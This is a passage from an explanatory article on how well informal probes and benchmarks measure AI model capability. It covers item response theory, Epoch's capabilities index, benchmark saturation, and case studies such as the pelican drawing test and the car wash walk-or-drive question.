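In late summer 2026, another group of researchers rebuilt Epoch's index with four axes instead of one: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. The four axes were clearly better than a single axis at predicting scores that the researchers had held back. But the test-takers included people as well as models. Most people find the puzzles easy and the science very hard, while many models are the other way round, so a single axis was bound to do badly. The scores also covered just 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark.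 The researchers got a consistent set of axes only after adding assumptions, such as that new models in a family usually improve on old ones.

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that Epoch's index puts models in a roughly trustworthy order, but the distances between them depend on the curve Epoch chose for converting scores into capability. Similarly, someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. Lewis also argues that the mix of benchmarks can skew the scale. If researchers add a lot of hard coding benchmarks, a model that is especially good at coding will rise partly because coding now counts for more.

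Tracking depends only on the order of models, so the complaint about distances matters little for it. The complaint matters more for the restricted range calculation, because u is a ratio of distances. If the scale stretched out the top end, the leading models would be further apart and the predicted fall in correlation would be smaller. Models that are close together are harder to rank on any scale, but how close they are depends partly on how Epoch built its scale.

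Despite these doubts, a single number still predicts a great deal. Zhu took four benchmarks meant to resemble paid professional work or the use of software tools, and predicted the scores on each from the other 11 benchmarks in the study. A plain average of the 11 accounted for 77% of the variation. Using three factors instead raised this to 81%, but with some other prediction methods the extra factors made the predictions worse. Even Lewis, who is very sceptical about distances along a single axis, accepts that the axis itself holds up better.

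However, the 77% depends heavily on the variety of models. In Zhu's analysis, release date and model size alone accounted for 46% of the variation. Among models of similar age and size, a single number would probably explain less of the variation.

### When a probe and the index disagree

These views lead to different explanations when a probe contradicts the index, as the pelican test did in April 2026 when a model running on a laptop beat Claude Opus 4.7. If strength is nearly one quantity, most disagreements come from luck or poor judging and should shrink with more runs and blind judging.

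If models have several distinct abilities, the probe may accurately measure one of them. More runs would then confirm the result, and the winning model should also do better on other drawing tasks, but not necessarily on anything else.

On Lewis's view, the index could also be at fault. Researchers can check this by weighting the benchmarks differently and seeing whether the two models change places. The weighting matters most at the top of a ranking. Sha and Zhao gave random weights to the six benchmarks on their leaderboard 10,000 times, and the leading model lost first place in 38% of the trials. With equal weights, the overall leader was only 441st in maths. The broad order was much steadier, and when they dropped one benchmark entirely, nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. Different weights could easily reverse two leading models a point apart on Epoch's index, but they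 are unlikely to explain a laptop model beating Opus 4.7.

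## What happens to a question when models outgrow it?

Restricted range makes a probe look worse because the models under comparison are close together. A probe can also fail to separate models that are far apart if it is easy for all of them. A times-table quiz can't separate an accountant from a professor of mathematics, even though the professor knows far more mathematics.

Exam designers study this problem with item response theory, a family of statistical models that relate the chance of answering a question correctly to the test-taker's ability and the question's properties. The theory starts from single questions, so it suits informal probes, which usually consist of one.

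### The curve for one question

In the two-parameter model, the probability P that a test-taker passes a question is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, P, the probability of passing, is one half. The discrimination, a, is how sharply P rises with ability around b. A graph of P against ability is S-shaped, nearly flat for weak test-takers, steep around b and nearly flat again for strong ones.

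The units of ability are arbitrary, but researchers often set one unit equal to the standard deviation among test-takers, which makes it a fairly large gap. Suppose a question has a discrimination of 1.5. When a model improves from the question's level to one unit above it, its pass rate rises from 50% to 82%. An equal improvement from two units above to three raises the pass rate only from 95% to 99%, which most people would never notice.

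### How much one run can reveal

Item information is a measure of how precisely a question measures ability at a given level. In the two-parameter model it is

$$I = a^2 P(1 - P)$$

This is largest when P is one half, because an outcome is most informative when nobody can predict it. Once a pass is nearly certain, seeing another one teaches people almost nothing. For a question with a = 1.5, the figures are:

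| Ability above b | Pass rate | Information | Share of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 | 100% |
| 1 | 82% | 0.34 | 60% |
| 2 | 95% | 0.10 | 18% |
| 3 | 99% | 0.02 | 4% |

After n independent runs, the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1/√(nI). Reducing it to half a unit takes about 7 runs for a model at the question's level, 39 for a model two units above it, and 164 for one three units above it.

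The number of runs needed to tell two models apart grows just as quickly. If their pass rates are P₁ and P₂, each model needs about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \frac{P_1(1 - P_1) + P_2(1 - P_2)}{(P_1 - P_2)^2}$$

runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Two models half a unit either side of b pass 68% and 32% of the time, so they need about 27 runs each. Two models that are two and three units above b need about 330. At three and four units, they need about 1,400. The gap in ability is one unit every time.

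Hardly anyone runs a favourite prompt 27 times. If each model ran it once, the two models around b would get the same result, pass or fail, 44% of the time, and the models two and three units above b would get the same result 94% of the time. Someone who tried the question once on each of the stronger models would almost certainly conclude that they were equally good.

The same loss occurs at the floor. Models two and three units below b pass 5% and 1% of the time, so telling them apart also takes about 330 runs of each. The pelican test was probably close to its floor in October 2024, since Willison later called the first drawings junk.

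Nobody knows the difficulty and discrimination of the famous probes, so the value of 1.5 is only an illustration. Estimating both would take results from many different models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) notes that running the same model repeatedly reduces noise but does not add independent test-takers.

### Lucky guesses and odd failures

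The two-parameter model assumes that very weak models always fail and very strong ones always pass. Neither is quite true. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a four-parameter version, which adds a lower limit c and an upper limit d:

$$P = c + \frac{d - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

The lower limit allows for guessing. A model that can only guess will still pass a multiple-choice question with four options about a quarter of the time. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper about exams for people, calculates how much information is lost to guessing. When a test-taker's ability matches the question's difficulty, a lower limit of c leaves (1 − c)/(1 + c) of the information. That is 60% for a question with four options and a third for a question with two, so three true-or-false questions provide as much information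 as one that nobody can guess. The loss is greater when the test-taker's ability is below the question's difficulty.

Guessing matters for letter counting too. Yank-Jacobs recalled that most 2024 models miscounted letters about half the time. Few words contain more than three of any letter, so models guessing between two and three would also have passed about half the time, and their results would have had nothing to do with ability. If models couldn't guess the answers, a pass rate of one half would have made these questions almost ideal for comparing those models.

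An upper limit below 1 means that even the strongest models sometimes fail. One cause is a wrong answer key, which leads to correct answers being marked wrong. Land and Bikel tested 114 models on 20,986 multiple-choice questions and looked for questions where stronger models were more likely to give an answer that differed from the key. GPT-5.4, another AI model, judged 95% of the 200 questions their method found most suspicious to be mislabelled.

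Failures unrelated to the task also lower the limit. Claude Fable 5.2 returned no pelican at its highest effort level because it had used up its tokens on thinking, so the missing drawing is no evidence of how well it draws.

The upper limit greatly changes how much we can infer from a surprising failure. On a question with a = 1.5 and an upper limit of 1, a model at the question's own level is about 45 times as likely to fail as one three units above it, so a single failure is strong evidence that a model is not far above the question. If the upper limit is 0.9, the weaker model is only five times as likely to fail. People who post a screenshot of a leading model failing an easy question are usually assuming an upper limit of 1.

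### Ratings and comparisons

A drawing can be partly right. One way to account for this is the graded response model, which gives each mark above the lowest its own difficulty. If a judge rates drawings from 1 to 5, there are four thresholds, and the chance of getting at least a given mark follows the usual curve around that mark's threshold. The lowest threshold might require a recognisable bird, and the highest a rideable bicycle with the bird's feet on the pedals.

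A graded question works like several pass-or-fail questions of rising difficulty, so it stays useful over a wider range of models. But models still outgrow it eventually. With a discrimination of 1.5, a model two units above the highest threshold gets the top mark 95% of the time, and the lower thresholds add almost no information about its ability.

Another approach is to treat the result as a fraction between 0 and 1 and fit the curve to its average. Takayama and Shimizu use the probability a model assigns to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. If two models both choose the right option, one with a probability of 0.6 and the other with 0.9, the fraction preserves a difference that pass/fail scoring would hide. However, many companies do not reveal these probabilities, and a model that reasons before answering may not have a usable one.

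People can also compare two drawings directly, as Willison did in June 2025. The Elo formula he used has the same S-shaped curve, with the rival's score in place of the question's difficulty. Models can't all outperform one another, so comparisons have no maximum score for them all to reach. But someone still has to be able to tell which drawing is better.

### How Epoch joins its benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same curve to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. The score of model m on benchmark b is

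$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α (alpha) is the slope of its curve.

Models tested on more than one benchmark link those benchmarks together. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 2, and model X scores 50% on the older one. Model Y scores 88% on the older benchmark, which puts it one unit above that benchmark's difficulty, and 12% on the newer one, which puts it one unit below. The newer benchmark is therefore two units harder. If model Z then scores 50% on the newer benchmark, it is two units stronger than X, even though X and Z were never tested on the same benchmark.

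The real calculation estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. Ho and colleagues searched for the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would not change the fit, so they fixed the scale by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

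The method only works if the linking scores are not close to 0% or 100%. Ho and colleagues note that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. Similarly, o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande. If Y had scored 100% on the older benchmark and 0% on the newer one, nobody could tell how far apart the two benchmarks were in difficulty.

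New benchmarks have a related problem. Few models do well on them at first, so nearly all the scores come from the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated how difficult these benchmarks are. They also use each benchmark's average score instead of the results on individual questions, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the index without changing any questions or answers.

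### Why steep curves wear out sooner

According to Epoch's documentation, a benchmark with a steep curve will probably saturate quickly. A score rises from 5% to 95% as capability increases by 5.9/α units, where α is the slope, so a steeper curve needs a smaller increase. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models' capability was growing by about 0.55 units a year. At that rate, a benchmark with a slope of 5 would go from 5% to 95% in a little over two years, and one with a slope of 10 in about half that time.

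The same trade-off applies to single questions. Doubling a question's discrimination from 1.5 to 3 makes it four times as informative about models at its own level, but only about a fifth as informative about models two units above it. The question that best separates this year's models can therefore be nearly useless for separating much stronger ones.

A benchmark can stay useful for longer by mixing easy and hard questions, because averaging the steep curves of questions with different difficulties gives a much shallower curve. An informal probe has only one question, so it doesn't benefit from this averaging. People tend to share a probe when it clearly separates the models available at the time, so the most popular probes may well have steep curves and stop being useful especially quickly.

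### Three kinds of ceiling

A probe can reach its ceiling because models have solved the task. If every strong model counts the letters in "strawberry" correctly every time, no better answer is possible, and only a harder task would separate the models.

Answers can also get the top score and still differ in quality. Two drawings may both deserve five out of five, even though anyone who saw them side by side would prefer one. A finer scale or a direct comparison would help distinguish them.

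The judge may also no longer be able to see the differences between answers. People who can't remember how a bicycle frame fits together may give a wrong frame and a correct one the same mark. The solution then is to use a judge who knows bicycles, such as a mechanic, rather than a longer scoring scale.

*SVGFaith* (2026), a study of how well automatic judges rate SVG drawings, allows a rough comparison of the last two problems. When a small AI model rated pairs of drawings on a five-point scale, it gave both the same score 27.1% of the time. Switching to a ten-point scale reduced the ties to 22.7%, while keeping five points but using a much larger model reduced them to 17.9%. In all three cases, the judge picked the right drawing about 90% of the time when the scores differed, so most of the improvement came from breaking ties. The judge evidently mattered more than the length of the scale,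 though some of the ties were probably between mediocre drawings and had nothing to do with a ceiling.

An outdated judge can also mark good work as bad. GenEval tests whether pictures match descriptions such as "five cars on the street", and it relies on an older automatic judge. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for generating pictures, reports that this judge failed 227 of the method's pictures and that GPT-5.5 rated 190 of those correct. GPT-5.5 checked only the failed pictures, so it could not have caught any undeserved passes. Still, if GPT-5.5's ratings were mostly right, an image generator could keep improving without its score rising.

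Human judges also disagree about which outputs are better. In *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (2025), five expert raters ranked pictures from eight models for 200 prompts. Their agreement was only moderate, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.36 between pairs of raters. The AI judges agreed with the experts even less, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.12 on a somewhat stricter measure. Experts who disagree this much can still produce a reliable ranking over 200 prompts because their differences partly cancel out, but one person comparing one picture from each model doesn't benefit from that averaging.

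*VectorGym* (2026), a benchmark for SVG code, had seventeen engineers and designers rate drawings by AI models together with the original drawings. The originals should have scored highest, but they were a reliable reference point on only two of the four tasks. Drawing from a written description, the task closest to the pelican test, was not one of them. If raters can't consistently recognise the original as the best drawing, a high rating is weak evidence that a model has mastered the task.

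When a test stops separating models, it is often hard to tell why. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), people graded open-ended answers by comparing them with experts' answers. The grades clearly separated a stronger tier of models from a weaker one, but within the stronger tier, all 28 pairs of models were equivalent to within five percentage points. The answers may have been equally good, or the graders may have been unable to see how they differed.

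### Which ceiling did the pelicans reach?

The best models of late 2026 had nearly solved the task. Willison was happy with both the bird and the bicycle in GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing, and the prompt requires nothing else. Not every model had solved it, since GLM-5.4 drew a bicycle that did not look as if it could steer.

"Great" also no longer distinguished Gemini's recent pelicans, because it described nearly all of them. Willison could still rank the three Gemini 4 models' drawings side by side, but Carbon's stood out partly for unrequested extras such as the sailor cap. When every bicycle is correct, the ranking depends increasingly on taste and has little to do with the task, even if the judge sees clear differences. Another judge could reasonably prefer the plainer drawing.

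In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 lost to a Qwen model running on a laptop. A ceiling does not explain this result, because Opus got the bicycle frame wrong twice and so had not reached the ceiling. If a correct frame counts as a pass, a = 1.5, and Opus was three units above the question while Qwen was one unit above, the chance of Opus failing twice and Qwen passing once would be about one in 10,000.

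So at least one of those assumptions is badly wrong. Opus may have been much worse at drawing bicycles than its general strength suggests, or the prompt may have had an upper limit well below 1 for Opus. Either way, a single curve based on general strength describes the result poorly.

### What a perfect score leaves out

Once test-takers reach a test's maximum score, statistical adjustments can't recover the differences between them. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) shows this with simulated test-takers whose true ability the researchers knew. As the test-takers became stronger and the test stayed the same, the share with perfect scores rose from 0.2% to 24.7%. Among the top fifth, the rank correlation between estimated and true ability fell from 0.55 to 0.28. A different ability scale gave almost identical results, because test-takers who answer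 every question correctly have identical data.

Models that all answer a question correctly may still differ in how they solve it. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether the way a model solves an easy problem reveals how it would do on harder ones. The researchers took questions that the three best models of one half-year had all answered correctly, and collected correct solutions to them from the next half-year's models. Using only these solutions, which all scored the same, they then tried to predict how strong the newer models were on harder questions.

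The best method had an AI judge compare two models' solutions and decide which came from the more capable model. Across 16 models, this gave a squared prediction error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 from assuming that each new model was as good as the average older one. When a judge scored each solution separately, the error was 1.01, which was not reliably better than that assumption. This fits the idea that the scoring scale no longer has room to separate the models, since comparing the same solutions directly gave much better predictions.

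When applied to early 2025, the method badly underestimated the maths ability of the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The error was 6.20 for those models and 0.24 for ordinary models from the same period. The judge had learned from older models what strong solutions looked like, and the reasoning models worked differently. People who judge models by the style of their answers could easily make the same mistake.

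The results give some reason to look closely at a model's answer to an easy probe instead of just checking that it is right. But the predictions drew on many solutions from each model and tended to improve with more questions, so one answer to the strawberry question, however elegant, would reveal far less.

### How many benchmarks are saturated?

Formal benchmarks reach their ceilings too. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text-only benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated if its scores can't reliably separate the top models and those models score close to the highest it allows. If the top models score about the same but well below that maximum, the benchmark has only stagnated, and it may separate top models again when a better kind of model appears.

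Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with the uncertainty in that gap:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1 - s_1) + s_5(1 - s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

Here n is the number of questions. The index is close to 1 when the five models score nearly the same and close to 0 when their scores are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

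That count depends heavily on how uncertainty is calculated. The usual formula divides by the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. For a benchmark with 400 questions and top five scores ranging from 92% to 95%, their formula gives an index of 0.86 (high saturation), while the usual one gives 0.05 (low). When Akhtar and colleagues tried the usual formula, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five saturation categories. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the index is more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

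The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. It measures only how close the top models' scores are to each other, and it treats the best score so far as the limit. If the top five models all scored 30% on a very hard benchmark, that benchmark would count as highly saturated.

Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of the formula. If the benchmark in the example had 10,000 questions and the same scores, its index would be 0.48 instead of 0.86. More questions do make small differences easier to detect, but this doesn't mean that large benchmarks are harder for models. An informal probe has only one question, so it is the least able to detect small differences.

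Akhtar and colleagues found no detectable difference in saturation between public benchmarks and private ones, which keep their questions secret. Only eight of the 60 benchmarks were private, though. Even if secrecy cut the rate of saturation from one half to one fifth, a comparison this small would miss the effect about half the time, so the result is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help. A secret question can still become too easy, because models can improve at the task without seeing it.

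About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but chance could explain a difference of that size. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

### Inside a saturated benchmark

A benchmark's average can hide many questions that no longer help rank models. Land and Bikel had to set aside 1,685 questions, 8% of their total, because every generative model gave the same answer. These models ranged from a tiny one with 0.8 billion parameters to the leading models of 2026, and their shared answer was usually correct.

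*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) looked at 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning benchmark built as a harder replacement for MMLU. A substantial share of them were already very easy for a set of 72 models released after June 2024. The remaining questions still separated the models fairly well, and MMLU-Pro had a smaller share of questions that poorly distinguished stronger models from weaker ones than MMLU had among older models.

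In both benchmarks, a few questions barely separated strong models from weak ones. On some MMLU questions, models that did well on the rest of the benchmark did worse than weaker models. An upper limit below 1 on the probability of a correct answer can't produce that pattern by itself, because the probability would still rise with ability. These questions might have wrong answer keys or measure something else.

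Item response theory can identify the questions that are still informative, but its estimates are least reliable for the weakest and strongest models, where people need them most. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) reports that the usual calculation assigns almost zero information to many benchmark questions, especially for these models. This is partly because the calculation treats each question's difficulty as exactly known. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty, many of the near-zero values disappeared.

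### A test that was too easy from the start

Some tests are at their ceiling before anyone uses them. The blog post *Introducing and Deprecating WoFBench* (jefftk, 2026) describes a quiz about Wings of Fire, a series of children's fantasy novels. The post is satirical but reports real scores. Two children aged 10 and 11 who love the books competed against leading AI models. Their father asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write the hardest questions it could for the children and for Gemini.

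| Test-taker | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.0 out of 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.8 out of 17 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 Pro | 16.3 out of 17 |
| Child aged 11 | 14.7 out of 17 |
| Child aged 10 | 5.9 out of 6 |
| ELIZA | 0 out of 17 |

The quiz clearly separated ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, from the three modern models. It could not separate the modern models from one another, and jefftk declared the benchmark "saturated on creation".

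Suppose all 17 questions were equally difficult and had a discrimination of 1.5. A perfect score would then be good evidence that Gemini's ability was at least 1.1 units above the questions' difficulty, but it would set no upper limit on that ability.

The judging was also imperfect. The father knew little about the books, so he settled disputed answers by letting the children discuss them, asking Gemini follow-up questions and sometimes checking the novels. He would not have noticed if everyone had given the same wrong answer. Some lost points were judgment calls, such as when a model read a trick question too charitably. So the task was close to solved, and the judge could not have reliably detected the remaining differences.

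Asking an AI model for hard questions may have been part of the problem, since a model is likely to write questions that it and its rivals can answer. But ordinary reasoning tests written by human experts were also becoming too easy. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) declared the usual recipe obsolete. That recipe calls for text-only problems that are easy to mark and that experts can solve in a few hours. The article recommends dropping at least one of these restrictions or setting tasks beyond what experts can do. Some tasks, such as making a program run as fast as possible, have no top score for models to reach.

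Even informal tests could still be hard for strong models if they used pictures. At a staff retreat, Epoch's team laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked AI models to find the step in the manual that first used each part. The best models got about 40% right, while people seemed to manage the task in well under half an hour.

A saturated benchmark can also contain a question that strong models still get wrong. GPT-5.5 Pro regularly failed the article author's favourite question from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It was something of a trick question, and people got it wrong too.

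## What did the car wash question measure?

A probe can split models cleanly into those that pass and those that fail without ranking them by strength. The best-documented example went viral in February 2026. A Mastodon user told four AI assistants he wanted to wash his car, then added, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

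Opper, a company that sells access to many developers' models, tried the question on 53 of them a few days later. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 chose "drive" when Opper asked each model once. When Opper asked each one ten times, only five were right every time.

Those five included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the strongest models of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a cheap Google model about a year old. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is newer and much stronger than Flash Lite, was right four times out of ten. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were never right. This table compares the results for nine of the models with their scores on Epoch AI's index.

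| Model | Index score | Right out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 154 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 150 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 146 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 141 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 138 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 129 | 0 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.28, but these nine models are not a random sample of the 53. Opper also left every model on its provider's default settings, so some may have reasoned much less than in the tests behind the index.

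Rapidata, a company that collects human feedback, gave 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5% said drive. Wunderlich concluded that GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten, was about as reliable as the average person. But a person would probably give the same answer ten times in a row, so the 71.5% mostly reflects differences between people, while GPT-5's score reflects one model's inconsistency.

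Opper has a commercial interest in the subject, since the article also promotes Opper's tools for making models more reliable. But the company published the data from every run, so others can check the counts.

### Luck from run to run

The models did about as well in ten runs each as they had in one, giving 106 right answers in 530 runs (20%), compared with 11 in 53 (21%). Wunderlich writes that the results got worse with ten runs, but the number of models that passed fell from 11 to five because the standard was stricter. A model that is right half the time will often pass once but will almost never pass ten times in a row.

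Even ten runs leave a lot of uncertainty about how often a model would be right in the long run. A model with a true rate of p gets ten out of ten with probability p¹⁰, which falls below 2.5% when p is less than 0.69. A perfect score is therefore compatible with a true rate as low as 69%. The same reasoning gives these 95% intervals for other scores:

| Right out of 10 | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|
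| 0 | 0% to 31% |
| 5 | 19% to 81% |
| 7 | 35% to 93% |
| 8 | 44% to 97% |
| 10 | 69% to 100% |

If GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were equally good at the question, a gap at least as large as seven correct answers against ten would occur 21% of the time. A gap of none against ten would occur between equally good models about once in 92,000 comparisons, so luck does not explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite beat GPT-5.2. More runs would only have confirmed that the much weaker model was better at this question.

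A right answer also doesn't show that a model noticed the problem. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, passed the single run by arguing that walking burns calories and that producing food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. It gave the same argument in all ten later runs but concluded each time that the user should walk.

### The pull of a short distance

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly seven models favoured walking. All seven are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the researchers could read the probabilities that the models assigned to each word. They placed a marker for the final answer straight after the question and calculated

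$$s = \ln p(\text{walk}) - \ln p(\text{drive})$$

This score is the log-odds of "walk" over "drive", so at zero the two answers are equally likely. At +2.2, "walk" is nine times as likely as "drive", and at +13.8, about a million times. The models did not generate any text, so the scores did not vary between runs. The researchers averaged over six phrasings of the question, all with the car wash 100 metres away. The number at the end of each name below is the model's size in billions of parameters.

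| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +13.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +12.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | +5.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.4 |

Six of the seven preferred walking in every phrasing. There was no steady trend with size, and Qwen3-14B was more firmly wrong than Qwen3-8B.

The researchers then blanked out the distance, which moved every model towards driving. Blanking out the goal of washing the car had smaller effects that went in different directions. They also replaced each part with a vaguer or contradictory phrase. Among the six models that failed, changing the distance mattered between 1.2 and 38 times as much as changing the goal, depending on the model and the replacement. Because this ratio varied so widely, Li and colleagues treat the result only as a sign of which part mattered more.

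Their more careful test varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked the same models about going to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if it is near. A model that fully accounted for the need to bring the car would recommend driving to the car wash at any distance. Instead, the models' preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both trips, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. Mentioning the car wash only shifted that preference towards driving by a roughly constant amount across distances. The six models that failed switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, and GPT-OSS-20B still preferred walking at 2 kilometres.

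GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving to the car wash at every distance, but its curve had the same shape as the others. It only weakly preferred walking to a coffee shop even 10 metres away (+0.9), so a modest shift towards driving was enough to produce the right answer for the car wash. Someone who asked only about the car wash would have credited it with an insight it may not have had.

### Why one model did well and badly

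GPT-OSS-120B answered all six of Li and colleagues' phrasings correctly but was right in only one of Opper's ten runs. The difference in distance (100 metres for Li and colleagues, 50 for Opper) is unlikely to be the reason, because the model already preferred driving at 10 metres in the longer experiment.

The wording also differed. Opper used the original question, while one of Li and colleagues' phrasings began "I want to get my car washed" and mentioned a "carwashing store". The biggest difference was probably in how the models answered. Opper asked for a choice and an explanation, and recorded the choice. Li and colleagues measured the model's preference before it had written anything, although GPT-OSS-120B normally writes out its reasoning before answering.

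Another part of their study supports this explanation. In it, 14 models answered a benchmark of 500 everyday questions in their own words. On questions like the car wash one, where an object has to be at the destination, GPT-OSS-120B was right 32% of the time. Of the five models in both experiments, it ranked first when scored by probabilities and last when scored by written answers. The two experiments used different questions, so the comparison isn't clean, but a model's rank evidently depends a great deal on how researchers collect its answers.

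### Small changes to the question

Reasoning settings also mattered in ordinary chat apps. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, by chorrocks, reports 89 single runs between March and May 2026, using a shorter question that put the car wash 100 feet away. GPT-5.2, 5.3 and 5.5 failed with thinking off and passed with it on, while GPT-5.4 failed both ways. With thinking off, all four gave the same wrong answer word for word, so they may share one source of error, and counting them as four separate failures would exaggerate the evidence.

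The instructions around a question can change the answer too. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of several sets of instructions. With no instructions, the model never answered correctly. When told to set out the situation, task, action and result in that order, it was right 17 times. In all 17 correct answers, it described the task as something to do with the car, such as getting it to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it described the task as getting the person there.

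Jo's first attempt at automatic scoring searched each answer for the words "walk" and "drive". Most answers contained both, so it marked them as ambiguous and gave every set of instructions a score of zero. A person reading the answers would avoid this mistake, but automatic scoring can go badly wrong even on a question with only two possible answers.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports a second experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 runs with the four-step instruction. That result rules out a true rate below about 96%. But when Jo put the same instruction inside the long prompt of a commercial interview-coaching program, the model was right in none of 20 runs with one user profile and six of 20 with another. Jo attributes the failures to lines in the long prompt that told the model to make its point first. In one run, it answered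 "Walk" and then correctly explained that the car had to be there. The long prompt differed in many other ways, though, so the order of answer and reasoning may not be the whole explanation.

Jo also never tested a question where walking was the right answer, so the four steps might have just pushed the model towards driving. Li and colleagues tried similar instructions on four models, using both kinds of question. Only one of 12 combinations brought a reliable improvement, of four percentage points.

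Opper later opened a site where people can put a question to many models at once. In Opper's poll *I want to wash my car*, stored by June 2026, 36 of 49 models chose walking and 13 chose driving. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which had both scored ten out of ten in February, now chose walking. Three of the 13 models that chose driving gave reasons unrelated to getting the car there. GPT-5.4 Pro's reason was that walking 50 metres would be physically demanding.

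In Opper's *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50m away*, another user replaced "walk or drive" with a choice between walking and taking the car. All six models chose to take the car, including five that had answered "walk" in the larger poll. GPT-5.5 answered "walk" at 50 metres in the larger poll and "drive" at 100 metres in Opper's *I need to wash my car*. Each answer comes from a single run, so any one of them could be due to luck, but luck is a poor explanation for five models changing in the same direction.

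Badly chosen answer options can also make a model's answer ambiguous. One user asked whether to walk or drive but offered only "yes" and "no" as options. GPT-5.5 explained that the user should drive and voted "no", reading the question as whether to walk (Opper's *I want to wash my car*). The vote count alone would not have shown whether "no" was right.

### Weak and negative discrimination

In the earlier examples, which used a discrimination of 1.5, a model at the question's level passed 50% of the time and a model one unit stronger passed 82%. With a discrimination of 0.2, the stronger model would pass only 55% of the time, and telling the two models apart would take about 1,600 runs of each, compared with 31 at 1.5. With a negative discrimination, such as −0.5, the stronger model would pass only 38% of the time.

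Some of the car wash results suggest negative discrimination. GPT-5 did better than its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In the June poll, GPT-5.4 Mini was right and GPT-5.4 was wrong. In chorrocks's runs, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters passed in both of its modes, while the larger Qwen3.6-Plus failed in all three. But people notice these comparisons because they are surprising, and in others the stronger model did better. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the nine Claude models tested in February, was the only one to pass. Overall, the results suggest a discrimination close to zero, perhaps slightly positive, though nobody has estimated it from many models under the same conditions.

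This also explains why repeating the question does not make it a better guide to strength. Suppose a model's pass rate P depends on its ability θ, the question's difficulty b and discrimination a, and a quirk u, which is how much better or worse that model does on that question than its ability predicts:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a(\theta - b) + u$$

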